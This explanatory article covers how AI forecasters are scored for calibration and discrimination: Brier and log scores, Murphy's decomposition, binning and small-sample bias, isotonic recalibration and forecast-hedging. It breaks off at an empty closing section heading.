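# Calibration and discrimination in the evaluation of AI forecasters

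## What do calibration and discrimination mean for a forecaster?

An AI forecaster is a computer system that states probabilities for future events, such as a 35% chance that a central bank cuts its interest rate in March or a 4% chance that a certain minister resigns by Friday. Most of these systems now run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Whether or not the bank cuts its rate, that one outcome can't show whether 35% was the right probability, so judging a forecaster takes a long record of forecasts. Such a record can be judged on two separate qualities. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen, and discrimination is how much the probabilities differ between events that happen and events that don't.

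The simplest case is a binary question about the future, which resolves yes (1) or no (0). The forecaster answers with a probability p between 0 and 1. The base rate of a set of questions is the share that resolve yes. A probability shows how confident the forecaster is, which a plain yes or no does not. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, a study of language models on prediction-market questions, point out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 give the same yes-or-no answer with very different confidence. A count of correct answers would treat them as equal.

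### Scoring a forecast

Two scores do most of the work. Write y for the outcome, 1 or 0:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −log p if the question resolves yes, −log(1 − p) if it resolves no

A forecaster's overall Brier or log score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Glenn Brier introduced the Brier score in 1950 as a score that forecasters could not game by reporting probabilities they did not believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that, among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open scores its members with the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

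Take a forecast of 0.8. If the event happens, the Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. The log scores (with natural logarithms) are 0.22 and 1.61. Some other forecasts, for comparison:

| Forecast | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Log if yes | Log if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
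| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The log score penalizes wrong forecasts near 0 or 1 much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.8 and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is about 50% higher, while the log score is nearly three times as high. If the forecaster gives it a probability of 1, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but the log score is infinite, which makes the forecaster's average log score infinite however good the other forecasts are.

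Both scores reward honesty, and for the Brier score two lines of algebra show it. Suppose the event really has probability q and the forecaster states p. The Brier score will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise, so the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero at p = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is q therefore gets the best expected score by reporting q. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

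Some scores that look sensible are improper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the example of absolute error, the distance between the forecast p and the outcome y. Its expected value is linear in p, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%. They also propose the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score meant to be easier to interpret. It equals (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so always saying 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. They call it strictly proper because it rises whenever the Brier score falls, but that isn't enough to make it proper. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error, which is improper. Over a long list of independent questions, the incentive to exaggerate becomes negligible, so the flaw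 does little harm in practice.

The other term in the algebra, q(1 − q), is the part no forecaster can remove. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and under 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. Easy questions therefore give everyone low scores, and a Brier score means little on its own. Metaculus' *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* describes an oracle that advertises a Brier score of 0.085. Even an ideal forecaster would score that well only on questions whose true probabilities are, on average, above about 91% or below about 9%. A score therefore needs a baseline for comparison. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Always forecasting the base rate scores the base rate times one minus the base rate, so if 10% of questions resolve yes, a forecaster can score 0.09 without reading any of them. Li and colleagues compare every model with a constant base-rate forecast because their questions do not split evenly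 between yes and no.

### Three forecasters in one city

Imagine a city where it rains on 30% of days, with three people forecasting rain.

Ada forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, and it rains on 30% of days, so her calibration is perfect. But her forecast is useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow, because it doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

Bruno forecasts a 60% chance of rain before every rainy day and a 50% chance before every dry one. His discrimination is perfect, and anyone who has noticed his habit can tell from his forecast whether it will rain. But his forecasts are poorly calibrated, because it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 50%.

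Carla tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to forecast a 100% or 0% chance of rain. Her forecasts are as sharp as possible, since sharpness is how far forecasts spread toward 0 and 1, regardless of outcomes. It rains on 30% of days after either forecast, so her forecasts have neither calibration nor discrimination.

| Forecaster | Calibration | Discrimination | Sharpness | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
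| Ada | perfect | none | low | 0.21 |
| Bruno | poor | perfect | low | 0.22 |
| Carla | poor | none | maximal | 0.50 |

Bruno knows everything about tomorrow's rain and still scores slightly worse than Ada, who knows only the climate.

Carla's case also shows why sharpness belongs in a different category, since anyone can measure it as soon as she gives her forecast, before the weather arrives. Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, quotes the standard definitions by the statisticians Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, in which calibration is a joint property of the predictions and the outcomes, while sharpness is "a property of the forecasts only". Older writers used the word differently. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, Sanders in 1963 split the Brier score into "validity" and "sharpness". His sharpness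 depended on outcomes because it measured the loss from giving the same probability to events that turn out differently, which is much closer to discrimination as used here.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Real records are messier than Ada's. Here is an invented one, with 100 forecasts at only three probabilities:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Resolved yes | Observed frequency |
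| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

A calibration curve (or reliability diagram) plots the last column against the first. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, every point falls on the diagonal. In this record, the 10% point lies above the diagonal and the 90% point lies below it. Unlikely things happened more often than the forecaster said, and likely things less often, which is the usual pattern of overconfidence. If instead the whole curve runs below the diagonal, the probabilities are too high.

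The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the curve down to one number. It is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09

Forecasters usually state many different probabilities, so analysts first sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and average the forecasts in each. The ECE can depend heavily on the choice of bins. If all 100 forecasts above were put into a single bin, the average forecast would be 41% and the observed frequency 42%, giving an ECE of 0.01. Nobody would use one bin, but less obvious choices also affect the ECE. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, quote a review which warns that the freedom to choose bins lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or not. They prefer to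 let an algorithm set the bins by merging neighbouring groups until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

For discrimination the common measure is the AUC. Pick at random one event that happened and one that didn't. The AUC is the chance that the event that happened had the higher forecast, with ties counting half. In the invented record there are 42 × 58 = 2,436 such pairs, and the AUC comes to 0.74. Bruno's is 1. Ada's and Carla's are 0.5, the value for no discrimination at all. (The letters stand for "area under the curve". The curve in question plots the share of events caught against the share of false alarms, as the threshold for predicting yes comes down.)

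The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If every 90% in the table became 52%, every 60% became 51% and every 10% became 50%, the AUC would still be 0.74, but the forecasts would be nearly worthless as probabilities. Dimitriadis and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster states them exactly, and another squeezes them into the range from 0.375 to 0.625. Both have the same AUC, but their expected Brier scores are about 0.17 and 0.21.

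### How a test of an AI forecaster runs

A language model may have seen the answer to a question in its training data, or may find it with a search engine, so the cleanest test asks only about events that are still open. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of such questions. It releases 1,000 every two weeks and gives developers 24 hours to submit probabilities. Some of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program writes the others from public data series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Metaculus holds a main tournament for AI forecasters every four months (*FutureEval*, 2026). The forecaster being tested is often a larger system built around a language model. In *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), several agents search the news independently and each produces a probability.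 A supervising agent then looks for points of disagreement, runs more searches and settles on one probability, which a fixed formula adjusts. The system uses many runs because Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable and a plain average of several very hard to beat. For comparison, organisers use market prices or forecasts from people, who may be members of the public, professional forecasters or superforecasters, who are selected for their record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

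Waiting for open questions to resolve is slow, so researchers also test models on past events, with a search tool that should return only what was available at the time. Alur and colleagues found that cutoff surprisingly hard to enforce, and added a test on live markets as a check. Li and colleagues gave their models no search tool. Human comparison groups cost money and go out of date. ForecastBench's organisers last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, so their comparison with newer systems relies on statistical extrapolation.

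### Why one score does not show what to fix

At the end of such a test the developer usually gets a single average, which can hide what a forecaster does badly. Ada and Bruno scored 0.21 and 0.22 but had opposite faults. Dimitriadis and colleagues found a similar case when they compared several services that forecast solar flares a day ahead, over 577 days. A Korean forecast scored 0.184 and one from Trinity College Dublin scored 0.193, where a constant forecast at the base rate would have scored 0.211. Despite their similar scores, the Korean forecast had good calibration and poor discrimination, while the Dublin forecast was somewhat better at telling flare days from quiet days but gave them the wrong probabilities.

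The two faults need different remedies. Dublin's forecasters could keep their method and correct the finished probabilities. That wouldn't help the Korean service, which needs better information about the sun or better use of what it has. A developer of an AI forecaster must likewise choose between adjusting the output and improving the search or the underlying model. The developer can't make that choice from the average Brier score alone, but can split the score into parts that measure each fault separately.

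A single score can also hide the separate effects of a change. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that prompting modestly improved the calibration of language models but hurt their discrimination. The Brier score alone would show only the net effect, which could be no change at all.

The difference also matters to users. A charity that can inspect only ten of its 200 projects mostly needs the riskiest ones at the top of the list, so Bruno would serve it perfectly. An insurer that sets premiums from the stated probabilities could not use Bruno's numbers without adjusting them.

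## How does the Brier score split into calibration and discrimination?

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published an identity that takes the average Brier score apart:

Brier score = REL − RES + UNC

Reliability (REL) measures miscalibration, so lower values are better. Resolution (RES) measures discrimination, so higher values are better. This sense of "resolution" is unrelated to how a question resolves. Uncertainty (UNC) depends only on the questions.

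### Deriving the identity

Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, reach Murphy's result by looking at the squared error inside groups of equal forecasts. Sort the questions so that each group holds all those with the same stated probability p. Write w for the group's share of all questions and f for the share of its questions that resolved yes. Inside the group, a fraction f of the questions scored (1 − p)² and the rest scored p², so the group's average score is

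f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

This is the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed frequency f in place of the true probability. Averaging over the groups (Σ adds up over all of them) gives

Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² + Σ w f(1 − f)

The sum on the left is REL. The sum on the right still mixes the difficulty of the questions with the skill of the forecaster. To separate them, note that f(1 − f) is the variance of a list of zeros and ones with average f. The outcomes of all the questions together have variance b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. Total variance always equals the average variance inside groups plus the variance of the group averages:

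b(1 − b) = Σ w f(1 − f) + Σ w(f − b)²

Solving for Σ w f(1 − f) and putting the result into the formula for the Brier score gives Murphy's identity, with

REL = Σ w(p − f)²

RES = Σ w(f − b)²

UNC = b(1 − b)

UNC is at most 0.25, which it reaches when half the questions resolve yes. RES lies between 0 and UNC. It is 0 when every group has the same frequency, and it equals UNC when all the questions within each group resolve the same way. REL lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 only for a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong. A forecaster beats the constant base-rate forecast exactly when RES is larger than REL.

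Ada forecast a 30% chance of rain every day, so her REL and RES are both 0 and her score of 0.21 is all UNC. Bruno forecast 60% before rainy days and 50% before dry ones, so his RES is 0.21, the highest possible. This cancels UNC, so his score of 0.22 is all REL.

The formula for RES uses the stated probabilities only to sort questions into groups. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance of rain before every rainy day and an 80% chance before every dry one would therefore have perfect RES and an AUC of 0. RES measures how well the forecasts separate the questions by outcome, even if the probabilities are backwards. REL includes the penalty for that error.

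### A worked example

Suppose three forecasters answer the same 200 questions, of which 80 resolve yes.

- A says 40% every time.
- B says 35% on 100 questions, of which 10 happen, and 55% on the other 100, of which 70 happen.
- C says 15% on 100 questions, of which 15 happen, and 65% on the other 100, of which 65 happen.

| Forecaster | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score | AUC | Brier score if recalibrated |
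| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.0425 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.1925 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.24 | 0.1775 | 0.76 | 0.1775 |

For B, REL is 0.5 × (0.35 − 0.10)² + 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.70)² = 0.0425, and RES is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.40)² + 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.40)² = 0.09.

C has the better score, but B is better at telling the questions apart. B's forecasts are not extreme enough. Someone who knew this record could replace B's 35% with 10% and B's 55% with 70%, which would lower B's score to 0.15. C's forecasts can't be improved this way because they already match the frequencies.

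The last column can also be used to read each term of the identity as a difference between scores, as Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*. REL is the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones (0.1925 − 0.15 for B), which is how much recalibration would improve the score. RES is the score of a constant base-rate forecast minus the score of the recalibrated forecasts (0.24 − 0.15), which is how much better the recalibrated forecasts do than the base rate alone. Siegert adds that the base rate is often too easy to beat. If a better simple forecast is available, such as one that follows a trend, an analyst can use its score instead. This reduces both UNC and RES but does not change REL.

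The solar-flare forecasts described earlier resemble B and C. Dimitriadis and colleagues report miscalibration of 0.007 and discrimination of 0.035 for the Korean forecast, and 0.034 and 0.052 for Dublin's. Recalibration would lower Dublin's Brier score to about 0.16 and leave the Korean forecast's near 0.18, which would put Dublin ahead instead of the Korean forecast.

### What recalibration can and cannot change

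Replacing every forecast p with g(p), where g is any strictly increasing function, keeps the forecasts in the same order. Platt scaling is one such function, as long as it multiplies the log-odds by a positive number.

Two questions have the same forecast after the change if and only if they had the same forecast before it, so the groups keep the same members and each group keeps its w and f. RES depends only on w, f and the base rate, so it doesn't change, and neither does UNC. The AUC also stays the same, because g preserves the order of the forecasts and every tie. Only REL changes, to Σ w(g(p) − f)².

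The function can reduce REL to 0 only if the observed frequencies rise with the forecasts, as B's do. If events forecast at 30% happen more often than events forecast at 40%, no strictly increasing function can match both frequencies.

No function of the stated probability can raise RES, because it must give questions with equal forecasts the same new forecast. It can therefore keep groups separate or merge them, but it can't split them. Rounding, for example, can merge two groups. If their shares are w₁ and w₂ and their frequencies are f₁ and f₂, merging them lowers RES by w₁w₂(f₁ − f₂)²/(w₁ + w₂). Rounding both of B's forecasts to 50% would lower B's RES from 0.09 to 0.

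Raising RES requires splitting a group into parts with different frequencies, which takes information that the stated probability does not contain. Suppose 50 of B's 35% questions concern elections and none of those events happen, while the other 50 concern prices and 10 of those events happen. A forecaster who noticed this could give 0% for the election questions and 20% for the price questions, instead of one number for all 100. This would add 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 to RES.

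Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, measure how much a forecaster loses by giving the same probability to questions it could have told apart. In their example, half the events have a 90% chance of happening and half have a 10% chance. The forecaster can tell which are which but says 50% for all of them. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.25. Of that, 0.16 comes from leaving out information the forecaster had, and 0.09 comes from chance that nobody with the same information could remove. So the information that raises RES need not be new to the forecaster. A language model may have read the decisive article and still given two different questions the same 35%. Using the article better or applying a correction that accounts for the question's topic would help, but a correction based only on the 35% would not.

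Strictly increasing recalibration changes neither RES nor the AUC, but the two can still rank forecasters' discrimination differently. Suppose that, on the same 200 questions, one forecaster picks out 20 that all happen but can't tell the other 180 apart. Another divides the questions into two halves, in which 25% and 55% happen. The first has the higher RES (0.040 against 0.0225) but the lower AUC (0.63 against 0.66). RES squares the distance between each group's event frequency and the base rate, so a small group with an extreme frequency can raise it a lot. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, find that the Gini index, a close relative of the AUC, will usually rank predictors differently from Murphy's discrimination term. They prefer Murphy's term because it is part of the same score that measures overall accuracy.

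### The same split for the log score

Bröcker, in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), showed that every proper score splits in this way. For the log score, a different measure of distance takes the place of the squared gap between p and f:

f log(f/p) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra log score from forecasting p when the true frequency is f. Averaging it over the groups gives REL, and doing the same with the base rate b in place of p gives RES. UNC becomes the entropy of the outcomes, −b log b − (1 − b) log(1 − b), which is the log score from always forecasting b.

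| Forecaster | REL (log) | RES (log) | UNC (log) | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| B | 0.107 | 0.205 | 0.673 | 0.575 |
| C | 0 | 0.138 | 0.673 | 0.535 |

C again scores better than B on the forecasts as stated, but B would again score better after recalibration, with 0.468. The proof about increasing functions still applies, because RES still contains only w, f and b.

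The Korean solar-flare forecast had an infinite log score. In the split by Dimitriadis and colleagues, only the miscalibration term is infinite. The discrimination term is 0.085, compared with 0.128 for the Dublin forecast.

### The choice of bins

A, B and C each use at most two different probabilities, but a real AI forecaster may give 200 different probabilities to 200 questions. Each group then holds a single question, so f is 0 or 1, RES equals UNC (its best possible value), and REL equals the whole Brier score. This happens to any forecaster that never repeats a probability, good or bad, so the split adds no information to the Brier score.

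The usual remedy is binning, but REL and RES then depend on the choice of bins, as the ECE does. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different calibration curves. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts were unstable too. Siegert split the Brier score of 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the previous one. With five bins, REL was 0.022 and RES 0.125. When he estimated the frequencies with a smooth curve (logistic regression) instead, REL fell to 0.010 and RES to 0.113. The estimated miscalibration was therefore more than twice as large with binning, although the forecasts and their Brier score were the same.

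Bins also break the identity. Murphy's derivation needs every forecast in a group to be equal, and inside a bin they are not. Stephenson and colleagues show that two more terms then appear:

Brier score = REL − RES + UNC + WBV − WBC

WBV is the variance of the forecasts inside their bins. WBC is twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes inside the bins, which is large when higher forecasts in a bin go with more events. Suppose an analyst puts all of B's forecasts into one bin. The average forecast is 0.45 and the frequency 0.40, so REL is 0.0025, RES is 0 and UNC is 0.24. These three terms give 0.2425, but B's actual score is 0.1925. Adding the WBV of 0.01 and subtracting the WBC of 0.06 gives the actual score. In Stephenson and colleagues' example, 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature in the Pacific, the three usual terms exceeded the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few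 bins.

Stephenson and colleagues add the leftover to RES because a one-to-one recalibration can't easily remove it. Doing so also makes the result depend less on bin width. Siegert's method, which takes differences between scores, puts the leftover in REL. Two analysts with the same forecasts and bins can therefore publish different values of REL and RES, so a reader who compares AI systems across papers needs to know which convention each paper used.

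With a single bin, the formula becomes a split that the psychologist J. Frank Yates proposed in 1982:

Brier score = UNC + (average forecast − b)² + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

Yates's decomposition needs no bins, since every term is computed directly from the forecasts and outcomes. Yates also divided the variance of the forecasts into the minimum needed to produce the observed covariance and an excess, which he treated as noise. The covariance depends on how far the forecasts spread as well as on discrimination. It is 0.03 for B and 0.0625 for C, although B discriminates better, and recalibrating B would raise it to 0.09. RES is therefore better for separating poor discrimination from poor calibration.

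### Small samples

Even without bins, chance distorts the split. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 100 questions, ten at each of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. The true REL is 0. But out of ten events with a 25% chance, two or three will usually happen, and sometimes none or five, so the observed frequency differs from the forecast. REL squares these gaps, so they can't cancel out. In a group of n questions with true frequency f, chance adds f(1 − f)/n to the squared gap on average, so this forecaster's expected REL is 0.017, which is more than the 0.015 by which C beat B.

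Chance differences between groups also look like discrimination, so RES in the same example is about 0.015 too high on average. The Brier score itself has no such bias, because the errors in the terms offset each other. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that the usual formulas overestimate REL and underestimate UNC. They usually overestimate RES when there are many small groups, but they underestimate it for a forecaster with perfect discrimination, whose RES equals UNC.

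Their correction estimates the noise in each group from its own frequency and subtracts it from REL and RES. They also prove that no correction can remove the bias completely, and a corrected REL or RES can be negative. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction in 100 simulations of 250 forecasts each, where the true values were known. The usual formulas put REL and RES about 0.003 too high on average. The correction left REL 0.001 too low and RES almost exact. But the estimates of REL had a standard deviation of 0.012 across simulations, around a true value of 0.034. Only more questions can reduce this variation. A benchmark with a few hundred resolved questions can detect gross miscalibration, but it can't reliably rank two systems whose REL differs by less than 0.01.

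The same bias inflates the estimated gain from recalibration. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the split of a finite record is too optimistic about the score that recalibration could reach, because it corrects the forecasts using the same outcomes it then scores them on. The error is small for B because each group has 100 questions. On new questions of the same kind, the recalibrated forecasts would score about 0.153 instead of 0.15. The error would be much larger with ten questions in a group.

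### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues remove the analyst's choice of bins by assuming that events with higher forecasts do not happen less often. Their method, isotonic regression, uses pool-adjacent-violators, the merging algorithm mentioned earlier. The outcomes, each 0 or 1, are sorted by forecast and start as separate groups. Neighbouring groups then merge until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise.

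For example, six forecasts of 5%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80% might have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The event at 20% happened and the one at 30% did not, so the algorithm merges them into a group with frequency 1/2. The event at 40% did not happen either, so it joins the group, whose frequency drops to 1/3. The frequencies now never fall as the forecasts rise, so the algorithm stops, and the recalibrated forecasts are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

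As in Siegert's version, the split comes from differences between scores. The original forecasts score 0.182, the recalibrated ones 0.111 and the base rate 0.25. Miscalibration (MCB) is 0.182 − 0.111 = 0.071, and discrimination (DSC) is 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139. The original score always equals MCB − DSC plus the base rate's score, and neither MCB nor DSC can be negative. When there are only a few distinct forecasts and the event's frequency rises with the forecast, as with B and C, MCB equals REL and DSC equals RES. The measures differ for the backwards forecaster who says 20% before rain and 80% before dry weather. That forecaster has perfect RES, but the algorithm merges all the forecasts into one group, so DSC is 0, which is closer to what most people mean by discrimination.

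In a 2020 preprint of the same paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues apply the split to 86 days of rain forecasts for Niamey:

| Forecast | Brier score | MCB | DSC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Past rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Statistical model without weather simulation | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

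UNC was 0.244, so the ensemble did worse than a constant forecast at the base rate. The split shows that the problem was calibration, because the ensemble discriminated better than two of the three forecasts that beat it. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration, but DSC also fell. DSC could fall because the correction was not simply an increasing function of the ensemble's probability, although with only 86 days the drop could also be due to chance.

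Isotonic regression chooses the bins, but it doesn't remove the small-sample bias. Since MCB can't go below 0, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have a positive MCB on average. In the six-forecast example, the algorithm changed 60% and 80% to certainty based on one event each. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance. The band assumes that the questions are independent, which isn't true of twenty questions about the same election.

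### Tournaments with unequal weights and mixed topics

Murphy had weather forecasts in mind, with one forecast a day and the same event every time. Forecasting tournaments for people and AI systems are less uniform, and Merkle and Hartman (2018) adapt the split to them in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. Their data come from a four-year geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Competitors updated their forecasts daily, and some questions stayed open for a week and others for months. To count each question equally, the organisers averaged the daily scores within each question and then averaged across questions, so each day's forecast counted for less on a long question than on a short one.

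The derivation also works when forecasts have unequal weights, as long as the weights add up to 1. In that case, w is the total weight of the forecasts in a group, and f and b are weighted frequencies.

The split is harder to apply to questions on mixed topics, because it can depend on which outcome is labelled "yes". Rain forecasts have a natural "yes", but questions in a list that runs from elections to share prices often don't. For example, "Will the minister resign by Friday?" could also be written as "Will the minister still be in office on Friday?" A consistent forecaster would answer 4% to one and 96% to the other and get the same Brier score. But the base rate changes with the wording, and with it UNC, RES and sometimes REL. One option is to label every question by whether the status quo changes, but that fails for questions about quantities. Merkle and Hartman instead shuffle the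 labels at random many times, split the score each time and average the results.

With yes-or-no questions, the shuffling pushes the base rate toward 50%, whatever the original wording. It would turn half of A's 40% forecasts into 60% forecasts, and those events would happen 60% of the time. UNC would rise from 0.24 to 0.25, and A's RES would rise from 0 to 0.01. A would get credit for knowing that "no" was the more common answer. B's and C's RES would also rise by 0.01, so comparisons between the forecasters would not change in this case. Merkle and Hartman acknowledge that the method changes what calibration and discrimination mean.

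One test of this decomposition used four forecasting systems, with 76 questions and 8,968 daily forecasts per system. The Brier score in this test sums the squared errors over all possible answers, so it can range from 0 to 2. The uncertainty term (UNC) was 0.769.

| System | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.198 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.149 | 0.597 |
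| 3 | 0.333 | 0.138 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.349 | 0.136 | 0.553 |

System 1 had the worst Brier score but the best discrimination. Its covariance in Yates's split was the lowest of the four, which suggests that its forecasts were not extreme enough. B's covariance was lower than C's in the same way. Subtracting discrimination from UNC gives the score each system would have had after perfect recalibration. System 1 would then move from last place to first, with 0.162 against 0.172 for System 2.

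That lead is small. Narrowing the bins from 0.1 to 0.05 moved System 2's discrimination by about 0.02, twice the gap between the two systems, though a change of bins would probably shift both systems' scores in the same direction. Merkle and Hartman's error intervals reflect only the random shuffling of labels, not the uncertainty from having just 76 questions, which thousands of daily updates on those questions do little to reduce. The method also requires all competitors to forecast the same questions at the same times, so it can't directly compare AI systems that chose which questions to answer.

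## Should a forecaster be judged on reliability, resolution or sharpness?

Splitting the Brier score into reliability and resolution doesn't settle which matters more. In the worked example, a user might prefer C, whose probabilities can be used as they are, or B, who discriminates better but needs recalibration. Others would compare the two on sharpness, provided both are calibrated, or on the total score alone.

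### The case for reliability

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who lands in a new city and hears a rain forecast. The locals may have learned which forecasts call for an umbrella, even if the stated probabilities are wrong. The traveller has no record of past forecasts to correct the number with, but doesn't need one if the forecasts are calibrated. A cautious person can then take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, and a hardy one only when it is above 99%.

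Calibration also lets a company separate forecasting from decision-making. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales model was not calibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to buy more than the model forecast. When the retailer switched to a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money until the team stopped compensating.

Forecasters may not notice their own miscalibration, so somebody else has to check for it. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a forecaster who follows the laws of probability and learns each outcome before the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. He also noted that people often treat calibration as a "minimal desirable property", though he did not think it enough to make forecasts good.

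### Calibration without knowledge

The main objection to putting reliability first is that calibration doesn't require any knowledge of the future. Ada was calibrated using only the base rate. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even the base rate. It treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which may choose any sequence of outcomes.

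A forecaster with a deterministic method loses this game because Nature can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The observed frequency of rain is then 100% for forecasts below 50% and 0% for all others, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

The forecaster can avoid this by choosing at random between forecasts, as long as Nature sets the weather before seeing the choice. Foster and Hart call their version forecast-hedging, and it makes new errors tend to offset old ones. Suppose it has rained on 56% of the days with a 50% forecast and on 57% of the days with a 60% forecast. A dry day would improve the 50% record, and a rainy day would improve the 60% record. The forecasts differ from the observed rates by 6 and 3 points, and the forecaster gives the one with the larger gap the smaller chance, saying 50% with probability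 1/3 and 60% with probability 2/3.

This works because the expected benefit to one record offsets most of the expected harm to the other. Each effect is the record's gap times the new error times the chance of choosing that forecast. If it rains, the expected harm to the 50% record is 1/3 × 6 × 50 = 100, and the expected benefit to the 60% record is 2/3 × 3 × 40 = 80. If it stays dry, the expected benefit to the 50% record is 100, and the expected harm to the 60% record is 2/3 × 3 × 60 = 120. The net harm is 20 either way, so Nature's choice makes no difference. More closely spaced forecasts reduce this net harm. With forecasts 10 points apart, the expected REL in the long run is at most about 0.0025.

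The forecaster can always find such a pair of neighbouring forecasts, or a single forecast with no gap, which is safe to use. The frequency of rain can't be below 0% after forecasts of 0% or above 100% after forecasts of 100%, so the gap must either be zero at some forecast or change sign between two neighbouring ones.

Nothing in this procedure predicts tomorrow's weather, and Foster and Hart call it "backcasting". Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, note that methods that ignore everything but the past record end up forecasting something close to the average of past outcomes, which they call "arguably not useful". Foster and Hart are not surprised that superforecasters and the website FiveThirtyEight are well calibrated, since calibration is so easy to achieve, but they don't suggest that either hedges deliberately.

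A stricter calibration test does require some knowledge. Dawid's theorem applies to the whole record and to any infinite series of days within it, as long as the decision to include a day comes before its weather is known. Suppose rainy and dry days alternate, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. The forecasts look calibrated overall, but it never rains on the day after a rainy day. To be calibrated both on days after rain and on days after dry weather, the forecaster must use the previous day's weather, which also improves discrimination. Ordinary calibration is therefore a sensible requirement for probabilities that strangers will act on, but a poor way to find out which forecaster knows most.

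### The case for resolution

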